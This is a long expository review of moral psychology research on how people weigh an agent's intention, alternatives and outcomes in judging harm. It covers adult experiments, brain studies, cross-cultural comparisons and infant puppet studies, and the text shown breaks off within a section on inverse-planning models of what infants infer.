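# Intention and Alternatives in Moral Judgment: Is Their Role Universal, and How Does It Develop?

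## What the universality claim says and how it is tested

Moral psychology studies how people judge conduct, such as whether an act was wrong, whether someone is to blame, or whether a punishment was fair. Many of its experiments examine how people judging a harmful act consider the agent's intention, meaning what the agent was trying to bring about, and the agent's alternatives, meaning the other acts open at the time, each with its own drawbacks and likely outcome. Psychologists have widely assumed that people everywhere consider both, and that they do so because of human nature rather than the laws and customs of particular countries. Most of the evidence came from industrial societies, especially Western ones. When researchers ran the same kind of experiment in communities of foragers, herders and small farmers, the results only partly supported the assumption. How far it holds depends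 on what "intention", "alternative" and "universal" mean, and on which question the experimenters asked.

### Grace and the powder

The usual experiment uses a set of very short stories that differ in one or two details. Young and Waytz (2013), in *Mind attribution is for morality*, retell the best-known set. A woman called Grace is touring a chemical factory with a co-worker and spoons some powder into the co-worker's coffee. The four stories vary whether the powder is sugar or poison and whether the label on the container leads Grace to think it is sugar or poison.

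| | The powder is sugar | The powder is poison |
|---|---|---|
| **Grace thinks it is sugar** | Harmless act: she sweetens the coffee | Accidental harm: the co-worker dies, though Grace meant only to sweeten the coffee |
| **Grace thinks it is poison** | Attempted harm: she means to poison the co-worker, and nothing happens | Intentional harm: the co-worker dies, as Grace meant |

In the cells where Grace is right about the powder, her intention matches the outcome, so people's judgments reveal little about which of the two they relied on. The mismatched cells separate them. An accidental harm is a bad outcome that the agent did not intend, and an attempted harm is an act meant to harm that fails to do so. Someone who judged by outcome alone would condemn the accidental poisoner and excuse the failed one, while someone who judged by intention alone would do the reverse.

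Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, used this design to study how the brain combines an agent's beliefs with the consequences of an act. (Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others.) Young and Waytz report that across studies with similar stories, almost all participants judge the attempted harm to be worse than the accidental one. In the review *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) reports that in several experiments people judged the harmless act least harshly, followed by the accident, the attempt and then the intentional harm. Intention therefore matters more than outcome, but people still judge the accident more harshly than the harmless act, although Grace's intention is equally innocent in both.

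### Intention and its neighbours

Researchers usually call the rows of that table "intention", which is a bit loose. From row to row, the story changes Grace's belief about the powder, and readers infer what she wants and intends. If she spoons what she thinks is poison into someone's cup, she presumably wants that person dead and is trying to kill them.

*Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality* (Cushman, 2015) distinguishes intention from motive, foresight and negligence. It analyzes the ordinary idea of intentional action as a causal chain with a plan in the middle. For example, a nephew wants money and believes that he will inherit when his uncle dies. From this desire and belief he forms a plan to poison his uncle, he acts on it, and the uncle dies. The intention is what the plan aims at. The motive is the desire that the plan serves, here the desire for money, and another nephew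 could have the same intention out of hatred. Foresight is what the agent expects to follow from the act, whether or not he aims at it, so the nephew may foresee his aunt's grief without trying to cause it. Negligence is a failure to take the care that could reasonably be expected. A nephew who keeps rat poison in an old sugar jar and forgets to warn his uncle does not plan to hurt anybody, but he is negligent because he did not plan for his uncle's safety.

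These distinctions matter to ordinary people as well as to philosophers. Young and Waytz describe an experiment by Woolfolk, Doris and Darley in which hijackers order a passenger, Bill, to shoot his friend Frank, who has been having an affair with Bill's wife. If Bill refuses, the hijackers will shoot him, Frank and the other passengers. In one version Bill wants Frank dead and welcomes the chance to kill him. In another he has forgiven Frank and obeys in horror. Bill means to shoot Frank in both versions, and Frank would die even if Bill refused. Participants nevertheless held Bill more responsible, and judged the killing more wrong, when he wanted Frank dead. A table with only one row for "bad intention" cannot show this effect of motive.

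For this reason, Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, varied belief and desire separately. In one story, Jenny, a student in a sculpture class, welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will travel down the metal, and whether the hand is burned, which makes eight versions instead of four. Belief affected judgments of both wrongness and blame more than desire did. Cushman finds this intuitive: serving a guest a cake you believe is poisonous is wrong even if you wish the guest no harm, but serving a cake you only hope is poisonous, with no belief that it is, is not wrong. Much of the effect that the literature attributes to intention may therefore be an effect of what the agent believed.

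Another problem with the accidental cell is that the story seldom makes clear whether Grace's mistake was reasonable, and readers decide this partly from the outcome. Young and Waytz report that participants think Grace's false belief less reasonable when the co-worker dies than when nothing happens, so the design does not fully separate belief from outcome. People who blame the accidental poisoner may be reacting to the death itself, or they may have concluded from it that she was careless, and researchers cannot tell which from the four cells alone. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review recent work arguing that psychologists have overlooked negligence as an explanation for harsh judgments of accidents. They add that bad outcomes still have some direct effect, especially on punishment, once perceived negligence is accounted for.

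The meaning of "intent" also differs between literatures. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) note in *The development of intent-based moral judgment* that studies of children commonly use the word to include foresight. A finding that six-year-olds make "intent-based" judgments may therefore mean only that they considered what the agent knew.

### Three senses of "alternative"

Judging someone negligent already involves considering an alternative. Cushman observes that to call someone careless is to compare the person's planning with the better planning a reasonable person would have done. This comparison is counterfactual, meaning it concerns what would have happened if something had been different. But "she had an alternative" can mean that another act was possible, that it would not have demanded too much of her, or that it was morally better, and an accusation normally requires all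 three.

Suppose that Ana smashes the window of a stranger's car to free a baby who is overheating inside. The far door was unlocked, and she could have seen as much. Most people would probably blame her a little for the window. Now keep her intention fixed, to get the baby out, and change only the alternatives:

- If every door was locked and breaking the glass was the only way in, no other act was possible, and the blame goes.
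- If a locksmith could have opened the car in an hour, another act was possible, but at a cost that the baby could not bear. The blame stays away.
- If Ana could have broken the window on the other side instead, the alternative was possible and cheap but no better, and nobody would hold it against her that she chose this window.

These verdicts are guesses about what people would say, but they show why a researcher who asks only whether the agent "could have done otherwise" may get a muddled answer.

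According to Malle, when people judge a harm that the agent did not intend, they consider whether the agent could have prevented it and whether the agent should have. "Could" covers both physical ability and the ability to foresee the harm, so Ana's case changes again if she could not see the unlocked door. "Should" concerns obligation. The sacrifice needed to prevent a harm does not clearly belong to either question. If a driver could avoid a cyclist only by steering off a cliff, the driver can avoid the cyclist in one sense but not in another, and people may disagree about the driver even if they agree on every fact.

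### Four claims under the word "universal"

Someone who calls judgment by intention universal might be making any of these claims:

1. People in every society have the capacity to judge by intention.
2. People in every society use it, at least sometimes.
3. Intention has the same weight, relative to outcome and everything else, in every society.
4. The capacity is innate, in the sense that it develops without anyone having to teach it.

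The third claim implies the first two (as long as the weight is not zero), but they do not imply it. The fourth is separate. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, discuss the proposal that mindreading is a "cognitive gadget", a skill that people invented and pass on, like riding a bicycle. If every society had such a gadget, the capacity would exist everywhere without being innate. An innate capacity might also go unused where people consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking.

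Barrett and Saxe distinguish three reasons why people in some society might ignore intention when they judge a poisoning. Either they *will not* consider mental states, since doing so brings too little benefit, perhaps because fixed social roles leave individuals few choices; or they *should not*, because their norms discourage it; or they *cannot*, because nobody has taught them the skill. Only the third explanation contradicts the claim that the capacity exists everywhere. But all three produce the same verdicts in an experiment with stories and rating scales, so evidence that people did not use intention is weak evidence that they were unable to.

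The claim about weight can refer to an average across all kinds of wrongdoing or to the weight in one kind of case. Barrett and Saxe argue that people everywhere consider mental states in some contexts and disregard them in others, and they reject the idea that whole societies pay less attention to mental states in every context. Kupfer and colleagues similarly argue that people share one flexible capacity and use it when the benefits, such as knowing whom to trust, exceed the mental effort and the social risk. On either view, the first two claims are true and the third is false.

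Barrett and Saxe point to evolutionary models in which cooperation remains stable even though everyone responds only to visible acts and outcomes. The universality claim therefore cannot be settled by arguing that societies would collapse if people ignored intentions.

### The strong and the weak moral intent hypothesis

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) stated the universality claim in a falsifiable form and tested it with participants in ten societies. They call it the moral intent hypothesis and distinguish two versions.

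The strong version says that considering an agent's reasons for acting is typical of the human species in *most* kinds of moral judgment, especially when someone is harmed. This suggests that those reasons play much the same part everywhere. A society whose members judged deliberate and accidental poisoning equally bad would count against this version, as would large differences between societies in how much worse they judged the deliberate poisoning.

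The weak version is that reasons for acting play *some* part in moral judgment in every society, though the part may vary with the society and the situation. Only a society in which no reason of any kind altered the verdict in any kind of case would refute it, so one poisoning story in which intention made no difference would not be enough. Such a society would be hard to identify with a handful of stories. This makes the weak version much the safer claim, and support for it correspondingly less surprising.

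"Reasons for acting" is also broader than intention. Barrett and colleagues include motives and circumstances, including mitigating factors such as self-defence and necessity. A man who hits an attacker in self-defence intends to hit him, but is arguably excused because he had no better alternative. So a society could satisfy the weak hypothesis by excusing self-defence, even if its members treated accidents exactly like deliberate harms and gave no weight to intention in the narrow sense.

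Participants who condemn an accident and a deliberate act equally may not have recognized the accident as an accident. Their ratings are evidence about how much weight they give intention only if they saw the difference, so Barrett and colleagues also asked how intentional each act was.

### Which question the participants answer

Malle divides moral judgments into plain evaluations (this was bad), norm judgments (this is permissible, or forbidden), and judgments of wrongness and blame. Norm judgments typically guide acts that nobody has yet performed. Wrongness mostly applies to intentional norm violations. Blame is the broadest, since people also blame agents for things they did not mean to do. Malle treats character and punishment separately, because judging character means drawing an inference about the person rather than assessing the event, and punishment is something people do to an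 offender.

In the experiments with Jenny, Cushman gave the same stories to different groups of participants and changed only the question, which everyone answered on a seven-point scale. The last column below gives the share of the variation in answers that depended on whether harm occurred.

| Kind of judgment | Question, as put about Jenny | Share due to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | How wrong was Jenny's behavior? | 3% |
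| Permissibility | Jenny's behavior was: (permissible to forbidden) | 3% |
| Blame | How much blame does Jenny deserve? | 22% |
| Punishment | How much should Jenny be punished? | 20% |

Cushman and colleagues illustrate the split with two nannies who each thoughtlessly leave an infant in a locked car on a hot day. One infant is unharmed because the car's vents happen to stay open, but the other dies because the vents close. People tend to judge the two nannies about equally wrong and about equal in character, but would punish the nanny whose infant died far more. Judgments of character can also differ from judgments of wrongness. Cushman's 2015 review gives the example of someone who has wished for years that an elderly neighbour would have a heart attack. He has done nothing wrong, but the wish alone counts heavily against his character.

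Not every study finds such differences. Malle cites several in which ratings of "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" hardly differed. He suspects that the method hid the contrast, because participants rated acts already performed and used the same sort of scale for every judgment. In the ten societies too, ratings of how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the agent's reputation were closely correlated. Cushman's data support the split between wrongness and punishment well, but it may not appear with every method or in every society.

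Where people's judgments do depend on which moral question they are asked, researchers can reach conflicting conclusions that don't reflect a real disagreement about the mind. Psychologists who followed Jean Piaget, a pioneer of research on children's moral thinking, tended to ask whether a character had been naughty or bad, and concluded that mature judgment rests on intention. Attribution theorists, who study how people assign causes and responsibility, tended to ask about blame and punishment, and concluded that adults first look for someone who caused a harm. Cushman suggests that the two groups reached different conclusions because they asked different questions.

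Comparisons between societies carry the same risk. According to Barrett and Saxe, Americans without legal training think the victim of an accident should receive compensation whether or not anyone intended the harm, and reserve punitive damages for conduct that outrages them. An observer who recorded only who pays whom after an accident could easily conclude that Americans do not care about intention.

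## How adults weigh intention against outcome

Cushman introduces his explanation of these split verdicts with two drunk drivers. Hal and Peter drink at a bar, drive off intoxicated and lose control on slick roads. Hal hits a neighbour's tree, while Peter hits and kills a young girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. The two men seem to have acted equally wrongly, but giving them the same sentence also seems wrong, since $250 is too little for killing a child and years in prison are too much for hitting a tree. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, because only luck separates the two men.

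### The two-process model

On Cushman's account, people evaluate a harmful act by two routes that start from opposite ends.

The mental-state process starts from the action. People consider what the agent believed and wanted, and they judge the act wrong if he believed it would cause harm or, to a lesser extent, wanted it to. They can do this even if no harm follows. The causal process starts from a harm. People look for whoever caused it and condemn that person. If there is no harm, this process yields no verdict.

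Judgments of wrongness and permissibility come almost entirely from the mental-state process. Judgments of blame and punishment draw on both the mental-state and causal processes, and the agent's state of mind limits how far people condemn him for what he caused. Cushman suspects that the causal process appears earlier in childhood and that the mental-state process later joins it without replacing it.

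Hal and Peter took the same risk in the same state of mind, so the mental-state process produces the same judgment of both, and people call their conduct equally wrong. The causal process starts from the harm each man caused, so it adds a great deal to Peter's punishment for killing a child and little to Hal's for damaging a tree. If Peter had been sober and a hidden steering fault had sent his car into the girl, he would still have caused her death. But people would find nothing to condemn in his state of mind, and the model implies that they would punish him far less.

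Cushman wrote 64 stories about eight situations, including Jenny's welding, and put each moral question to 160 people. They readily blamed agents who tried to cause harm and failed. What the agent believed and wanted made as much difference to their judgments when nobody got hurt as when somebody did. These results conflict with the attribution theorists' older single-process account, in which people look first for whoever caused a harm. On that account, someone who caused no harm should escape blame, however malicious he was.

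### When the harm has another cause

That result counts against the older account, but it does not establish two processes, because a single process could add up points for bad intentions and bad outcomes. Cushman therefore looked for signs that two processes compete. In his third experiment, the partner was always burned, but Jenny did not always cause the burn. When she did not, the partner let go of the metal in time and then picked up a different piece, which was hot. The table compares this experiment with the earlier ones, in which the partner was burned in only some versions. The figures are shares of the variation in average ratings.

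| Question | What the stories varied | Belief | Desire | Outcome or cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | Whether harm occurred | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Wrongness | Whether Jenny caused the harm | 64% | 18% | 6% |
| Blame | Whether harm occurred | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Blame | Whether Jenny caused the harm | 25% | 3% | 56% |
| Punishment | Whether harm occurred | 38% | 30% | 20% |
| Punishment | Whether Jenny caused the harm | 36% | 10% | 36% |

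Oddly, people blamed a malicious Jenny less when her partner was burned by something else than when her partner was unhurt, even though her plan was the same and failed in both cases. Cushman calls this "blame blocking". The burn makes people look for its cause, and when they find that Jenny didn't cause it, they blame her less without fully considering what she was trying to do. When there is no burn, they don't look for a cause, so they give her malice their full attention.

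The second accident may have reduced blame by distracting people. Cushman replies that distraction should also have softened judgments of wrongness, which he treats as unchanged. Those judgments did fall by a small but statistically significant amount, so some general softening may have contributed to the drop in blame, though that drop was much larger.

In a fourth experiment, a runner, Brown, sprinkles poppy seeds on his rival Smith's salad, wrongly convinced that Smith is fatally allergic to them. In one version Smith is fine. In the other he dies because the salad contains hazelnuts, to which he really is allergic. Participants acted as jurors, 200 for each version. When Smith died, 34.5% gave Brown no prison time, compared with 19.5% when Smith lived. In a second sample, with 100 participants per version, the figures were 45% and 16%. Among participants who did send Brown to prison,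 sentences did not differ significantly between versions. Blocking would produce this pattern if people either stop after judging the cause or go on to judge the intention. But the evidence comes from a single pair of stories, as Cushman acknowledges. The second story, as printed in the article, also mistakenly gives the hazelnut allergy to Brown instead of Smith, which could have confused participants if they saw the same error.

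The percentages in the table depend on how much each factor varies across the stories. Outcome might well account for a larger share if the stories involved a death instead of a burned hand. The percentages also describe averages over at least ten people per story, which hide much of the disagreement between individuals.

Many studies report a different measure, partial eta squared, which divides the variation due to one factor by that variation plus random error, leaving out variation explained by other factors. This can make a small effect look large. In Cushman's wrongness ratings, outcome accounted for 3% of the variation but had a partial eta squared of 0.54. *Neuroanatomical correlates of forgiving unintentional harms* reports values of 0.82 for intention and 0.72 for outcome in 49 adults, but this does not mean that outcome explained 72% of the variation in their judgments. Their judgments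 also departed from Cushman's additive pattern, because a bad outcome made more difference when the agent meant well.

### Does a bad outcome only suggest negligence?

Someone who concludes from the co-worker's death that Grace was careless is inferring her state of mind from the outcome, which Kupfer and colleagues call "backwards inference". If such inferences explained the whole effect of outcome, there would be no need to posit a separate causal process.

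The most thorough test comes from Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck* (2019). In one story, Anna fills a bath, tells her two-year-old son to stand beside it, and leaves for five minutes to answer the phone. She returns to find him drowned. In the other, Beth does the same, but her son is still standing where she left him. Each of 196 online participants in the United States read only one story. Those who read Anna's judged her more harshly than the others judged Beth, by 0.44 standard deviations for wrongness, 0.39 for blame and 0.79 for punishment. Another 95 people read both stories and rated both mothers. Of these, 89% rated the two acts as equally wrong and 87% gave the mothers equal blame, but only 64% gave them equal punishment.

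To find out where the difference came from, Kneer and Machery had 566 people judge one mother and then answer questions about what she knew and how risky her conduct was. Participants credited Anna and Beth with the same knowledge. But they put the average chance of an accident at 59% for Anna, whose boy drowned, and 47% for Beth, whose boy did not, and they agreed more strongly that Anna should have seen the danger. Statistically, the higher estimate of risk accounted for the difference in perceived negligence, which in turn accounted for part of the difference in judged wrongness.

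The result was clearer for a second story, about a toymaker who does not test his paint for lead. Once Kneer and Machery took perceived risk and negligence into account, the outcome no longer had a detectable effect on judgments of wrongness or blame, but it still affected judgments of punishment.

Studies of careless driving support the same conclusion. *They should have known better* found that outcome had a fairly slight effect on judgments of blame and wrongness, and that perceived negligence largely explained this effect. Most participants punished the driver heavily when, and only when, she had been negligent and the outcome was bad. Nobes and Panagiotaki, who report the same pattern for punishment, ask whether people are showing hindsight bias or reasonably updating their opinion. Updating could be reasonable because a child's drowning is some evidence that the bathroom was dangerous.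 Kneer and Machery answer that, under the law and most ethical theories, negligence depends on the risk as it stood when the agent acted. By that standard, learning that the boy drowned does not make it rational to call Anna more negligent than Beth.

For careless accidents, the rival reading explains judgments of wrongness and blame well but judgments of punishment poorly. The results also count against part of Cushman's model, because blame followed the same pattern as wrongness in these experiments, while punishment followed a different one.

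The negligence explanation has limits. Participants rated negligence after they had judged the mother, so some may have called her careless because they already condemned her. Reading both stories side by side may also have led participants to judge them consistently, and Kneer and Machery note that in ordinary life people rarely have the lucky case to compare. More seriously, negligence cannot explain why people blame Jenny less when she tries to burn her partner's hand and fails than when she succeeds. She acts just as deliberately either way, and Cushman found the widest gap between blame and wrongness in this case. Neither the bath story nor the toymaker story tests whether a failed attempt looks less dangerous in hindsight, which might explain the lower blame.

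### Judging under cognitive load

If considering intention takes mental effort, people who are busy with something else should rely more on outcomes. *A non-mentalistic cause-based heuristic in human social evaluations* (Buon et al., 2013) reports an experiment in which adults watched animated cartoons of someone harming a victim by accident. Adults normally judge such a person leniently, but participants who had to do a difficult task at the same time judged harshly, giving more weight to the harm the person had caused than to the harmless intention. The extra task did not make intentions harder to detect than causes, so these participants seem to have noticed that the harm was accidental and still not excused it.

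In *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Intent‐Based Moral Judgment* (2021), Martin, Buon and Cushman found that cognitive load made accidental harm seem more wrong, but did not change judgments of attempted harm or of how much punishment an agent deserved. The change in children's judgments is selective in the same ways.

Busy participants did not become more lenient towards a failed poisoner, who has done no damage. They should have if they could no longer use intention, so the result does not fit well with the simple idea that using intention is hard. People seem to need effort specifically to let an innocent intention outweigh a harm that has plainly happened. If so, people who differ in how much effort they are willing to make should differ mainly in how they judge accidents.

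### Evidence from the brain

Neuroscientists have concentrated on the right temporoparietal junction, a brain area above and behind the ear that becomes more active when people think about what others are thinking. Young and colleagues scanned participants in 2007 as they read stories like the one about Grace and the powder. The area was active for all four types of story and most active for attempted harm, where the agent's belief is the only ground for condemnation. Cushman points out that the study found signs of mental conflict only for accidental harm, the one case in which his proposed causal process would lead people to condemn the agent and his mental-state process would lead them to excuse her.

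A brain scan can show that activity accompanies a judgment, but not whether the judgment depends on that activity. The temporo-parietal junction is also not specific to thinking about minds. Young, Dodell-Feder and Saxe (2010), in *What gets the attention of the temporo-parietal junction?*, note that other research links it to attention. Activity there while someone reads about a failed poisoning may therefore mean only that the story holds the reader's attention.

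Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, applied a magnetic field to the skull to briefly disrupt the activity of brain cells in this region. Participants received the stimulation before making their judgments in one experiment (for 25 minutes, according to MIT News) and during them in the other. Compared with stimulation of a control site, it led them to rely less on the agent's state of mind and, in particular, to find attempted harm more permissible. The change was modest. Rebecca Saxe, one of the researchers, said the stimulation biases moral judgments without reversing them (Paddock, *Medical News Today*).

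Later experiments make the role of the right temporoparietal junction less clear. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, passed a weak electric current through this area on both sides of the head. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, participants assigned less blame for failed attempts to cause harm when the current ran in the direction that usually dampens the right side and excites the left. Because both sides were stimulated at once, the result cannot be attributed specifically to the right side. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, observe that stimulation mainly affects judgments of attempted harm in some studies and of accidental harm in others. They suggest that the area may contribute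 to moral judgment in more than one way.

Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions*, tested whether the pattern of activity within the area differs between accidents and deliberate harms. They measured how closely the patterns for two sets of stories resembled each other. Across three experiments with 53 adults, the average similarity (a transformed correlation) was 0.96 for stories of the same kind and 0.81 for stories of different kinds. They found no reliable difference in the other areas they examined that are involved in thinking about minds. Among the 29 participants whose judgments they could compare with their scans, those whose patterns differed more also distinguished more sharply between accidents and deliberate harms (r = 0.6, or about a third of the variation between people).

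Sixteen autistic adults showed no such difference in their patterns of brain activity. But autistic participants still judged deliberate harms far worse than accidents, and the gap was only slightly smaller than for other participants. Either people can distinguish the two without this pattern, or the scanner is too coarse to detect how autistic adults do it. The brain studies support the view that beliefs and intentions feed into these judgments, but they don't establish how much weight people in general give to intention. They also don't show that the capacity is innate, since learned skills depend on particular parts of the brain too.

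### Where intention counts for less

Barrett and Saxe's argument that people everywhere disregard mental states in some contexts applies to Western adults too. In the opening example of Young and Saxe (2011), a hunter fires at a bird and hits his hunting partner. People generally forgive him, but they are less forgiving about purity violations, which are acts such as incest that many people find defiling even when nobody gets hurt. *Moral Judgment and Deontology* (May, 2014) summarizes the findings as showing that people tend to condemn incest even if it is accidental, for instance when the couple do not know that they are related. *When minds matter for moral judgment* (Chakroff, Dungan and colleagues, 2015) reports a parallel in the brain. Patterns of activity distinguished deliberate from accidental acts when the acts were harmful but not when they were impure.

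The difference between harm and purity may come from the purity stories used. Accidental incest is a much stranger event than a hunting accident, and the two also differ in how serious they seem and in whether the act affects the agent or somebody else. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this objection. The difference may be entirely an artefact of the stories, or it may be real but smaller once researchers control for such features. Brain scans cannot show which version is right, because participants in the scanner would be reacting to the same kinds of story.

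A driver with a faulty speedometer may break the speed limit without knowing it and still get a fine. Lawyers call this strict liability, meaning that someone is responsible for an outcome whatever they intended or knew. Giffin and Lombrozo (2016), in *Wrong or Merely Prohibited*, found that ordinary people's moral judgments partly follow the law here. Ignorance and deception excused an agent less for strict-liability offences than for other crimes, and participants regarded the rules behind those offences as more arbitrary. This makes some sense, because if driving at 31 miles an hour is an offence only because the authorities set the limit at 30, a driver's innocent state of mind doesn't change whether they broke it.

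The balance also depends on whether people are judging as victims or onlookers, and on whether they are blaming or praising. In *Which Matters More* (2025), 623 Chinese adults read stories adapted from the 2007 brain study. Their ratings of how bad the agent's intention was predicted blame much more strongly than their ratings of how bad the outcome was (standardized coefficients of 0.70 and 0.26). For praise, outcome mattered more than intention. Outcome also mattered more for blame when participants imagined being the victims. Onlookers relied on intention less when the harm was severe than when it was minor. Nearly all the experiments on Grace, Jenny and the two mothers had participants judge as onlookers, which may be where intention counts most.

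## Whether infants and toddlers judge by intention

Babies in experiments also judge as onlookers. An infant watches one puppet do something to another, and a researcher notes which puppet the infant then prefers. If babies favour whoever meant well before they can talk, it is harder to argue that people consider intention only because their society has taught them to. Studies from a few laboratories suggest that infants show this preference from about eight months. However, a much larger study in 2025 failed to find the simpler preference that this research began with.

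### Helpers and hinderers

The method comes from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007). The infant watches a wooden shape with eyes, the climber, try and fail to get up a steep hill. In some scenes a second shape, the helper, pushes the climber up from below. In others a third shape, the hinderer, pushes it back down. The scenes alternate until the infant loses interest. An experimenter then holds out the helper and the hinderer, and the one the infant reaches for counts as the choice. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

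Neither character had done anything to the infants, so Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom concluded that the infants were evaluating the two by how they treated somebody else. To check whether infants just like things that push upwards, the researchers replaced the climber with an object that had no eyes and presumably no goals. Infants then showed no preference between the shape that pushed it up and the one that pushed it down.

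Other studies used scenes without a hill. Woo and Spelke (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, mention puppets that struggle to open a box with a toy inside, or that want back a ball they were playing with. To avoid influencing the infant, researchers have the parent turn away and close their eyes, keep the experimenter holding the puppets from knowing which one helped, and count a touch only if the infant looked at that puppet first.

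In the hill scene, the helper and the hinderer both do what they intend, as Grace does in the two stories where she is right about the powder. Infants would prefer the helper whether they cared about intentions or only about outcomes, so researchers needed characters who fail to do what they intend.

### Failed attempts and accidents

Hamlin (2013), in *Failed attempts to help and harm*, used the puppet with the box. A successful helper got the box open for it, and a successful hinderer kept the box shut. A failed helper tried to open the box and couldn't. A failed hinderer tried to keep it shut, but the puppet got in anyway. Infants then chose between two of the four characters. The table gives the eight-month-olds' choices, as *Preschoolers Focus on Others’ Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* describes them.

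| Characters on offer | What differs between them | Preference at eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Successful helper, failed hinderer | Intention (the box opens for both) | Successful helper |
| Failed helper, successful hinderer | Intention (the box stays shut for both) | Failed helper |
| Failed helper, failed hinderer | Intention and outcome, in opposite directions | Failed helper |
| Successful helper, failed helper | Outcome | None |
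| Failed hinderer, successful hinderer | Outcome | None |

The comparison between the failed helper and the failed hinderer is the main test of intention against outcome. Infants who judged by outcome should have reached for the failed hinderer, because that scene ends well, with the box open. The last two rows are weaker evidence. The infants may have shown no preference because they were indifferent to outcome when the intentions matched, or because the group was too small to reveal a preference that exists.

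Five-month-olds preferred the successful helper to the successful hinderer but had no preference in any pair that included a failure, according to *Social evaluation of intentional, truly accidental, and negligently accidental helpers and harmers* (Woo, Steckler and colleagues, 2017). Sensitivity to intention may develop between five and eight months, or the younger infants may have been unable to follow the more complicated scenes.

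Woo and colleagues studied accidents, which may be harder to judge than failed attempts. In a failed attempt, the infant can see what the agent intends, but in an accident the infant sees a vivid outcome and has to notice that nobody intended it. Their ten-month-olds watched a tiger puppet with a toy moose and a tall clear shelf. In the harming version, the tiger struggles to put the moose on top of the shelf and finally succeeds, and then a dog knocks the shelf over. In the helping version, the tiger wants the moose down from the shelf but cannot reach it, so knocking the shelf over helps him. One dog watches the tiger's efforts and then pushes the shelf over on purpose. The other dog is offstage during those efforts, then comes back, runs for a rubber duck and clips the shelf with its shoulder on the way.

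Of the 32 infants who saw the harming version, 23 chose the clumsy dog, while 22 of the 32 who saw the helping version chose the deliberate one. This reversal makes the experiment persuasive, because a baby who disliked clumsiness, or preferred the dog it had seen for longer, would have chosen the same dog in either version. However, the helping result is borderline (p = 0.050), and another 47 infants began the experiment but contributed no data. The noise of the falling shelf upset many of them.

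In a second experiment, the clumsy dog stayed onstage and saw what the tiger wanted before running for the duck. Woo and colleagues call this dog negligent, though they varied only whether it could foresee its effect on the tiger, because they found carelessness itself hard to stage for babies. This time 20 of 32 infants chose the clumsy harmer over the deliberate one, and 17 of 32 chose the deliberate helper over the clumsy one. Neither figure differs reliably from half. Woo and colleagues suggest that infants may regard a foreseeable accident as somewhat intentional. But 20 of 32 is not much lower than the first experiment's 23 of 32, so the comparison between the two experiments is weak evidence for this.

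Their third experiment was a better test. Another 64 infants chose between two clumsy dogs, one that had seen the tiger's efforts and one that had not. The infants preferred the ignorant dog when the crash did harm, and had no reliable preference when it helped. Both dogs moved in the same way, so the infants seem to have judged the other dog more harshly because it knew what the tiger wanted. If the result holds up, ten-month-olds make something like the allowance that adults make for a person who could not have known better.

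### A model of what the helper knows

*The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that also relied on knowledge to test several explanations against each other. On the mentalistic account, infants think the helper wants the other puppet to get whatever that puppet wants. On a cue-based account, infants respond to something visible, such as upward pushing or the opening of a box. On one of the accounts in between, infants work out what the needy puppet wants and like whoever brings it about, without considering what the helper had in mind.

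In the experiment's first condition, a lion repeatedly grasps one of two toys, say a duck rather than a flower, while two elephants watch. Then doors block the way to both toys. One elephant lifts the door in front of the duck, and the other lifts the door in front of the flower. The second condition is the same, except that the elephants are away while the lion is choosing. In the third condition, the elephants are there, but the duck is the only toy on offer, so grasping it does not reveal a preference. The elephants' own actions are identical in all three conditions.

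Hamlin and colleagues turned the mentalistic account into a model by means of "inverse planning". The model assumes that agents choose actions that are likely to achieve their goals, given what they believe, and it reasons backwards from the action:

P(G, B | A) ∝ P(A | G, B) × P(G, B)

Here A is the action, G the agent's goal and B the agent's beliefs. The probability of a particular goal and set of beliefs, given the action, is proportional to how likely an agent with them would be to act that way, multiplied by how plausible they were beforehand.

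Suppose an elephant knows that the lion prefers the duck. A helpful elephant would then open the duck's door and a hindering one would open the flower's, so opening the duck's door is evidence that the elephant is helpful. An elephant that does not know the lion's preference might open either door, whether it is helpful or not, so its choice is not evidence either way. To judge the elephant, the observer therefore has to infer what the elephant could have concluded about the lion.

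For each account, the table gives the predicted share of infants who choose the elephant that opened the way to the toy the lion had grasped.

| Account | Elephants saw the lion choose | Elephants were away | Lion had only one toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mentalistic model | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Infants ignore what the elephants know | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Infants treat any grasped toy as the lion's goal | 80% | 80% | 80% |
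| Infants do not distinguish the elephants | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **What infants chose (30 in each condition)** | **24 (80%)** | **14 (47%)** | **14 (47%)** |

A cue-based account predicts one of the two patterns in the rows above the infants' choices. Infants should favour the same elephant in every condition if lifting a particular door is an attractive cue, and should never favour either elephant if it isn't. Only the full model predicts a preference that disappears when the elephants have not seen the lion choose.

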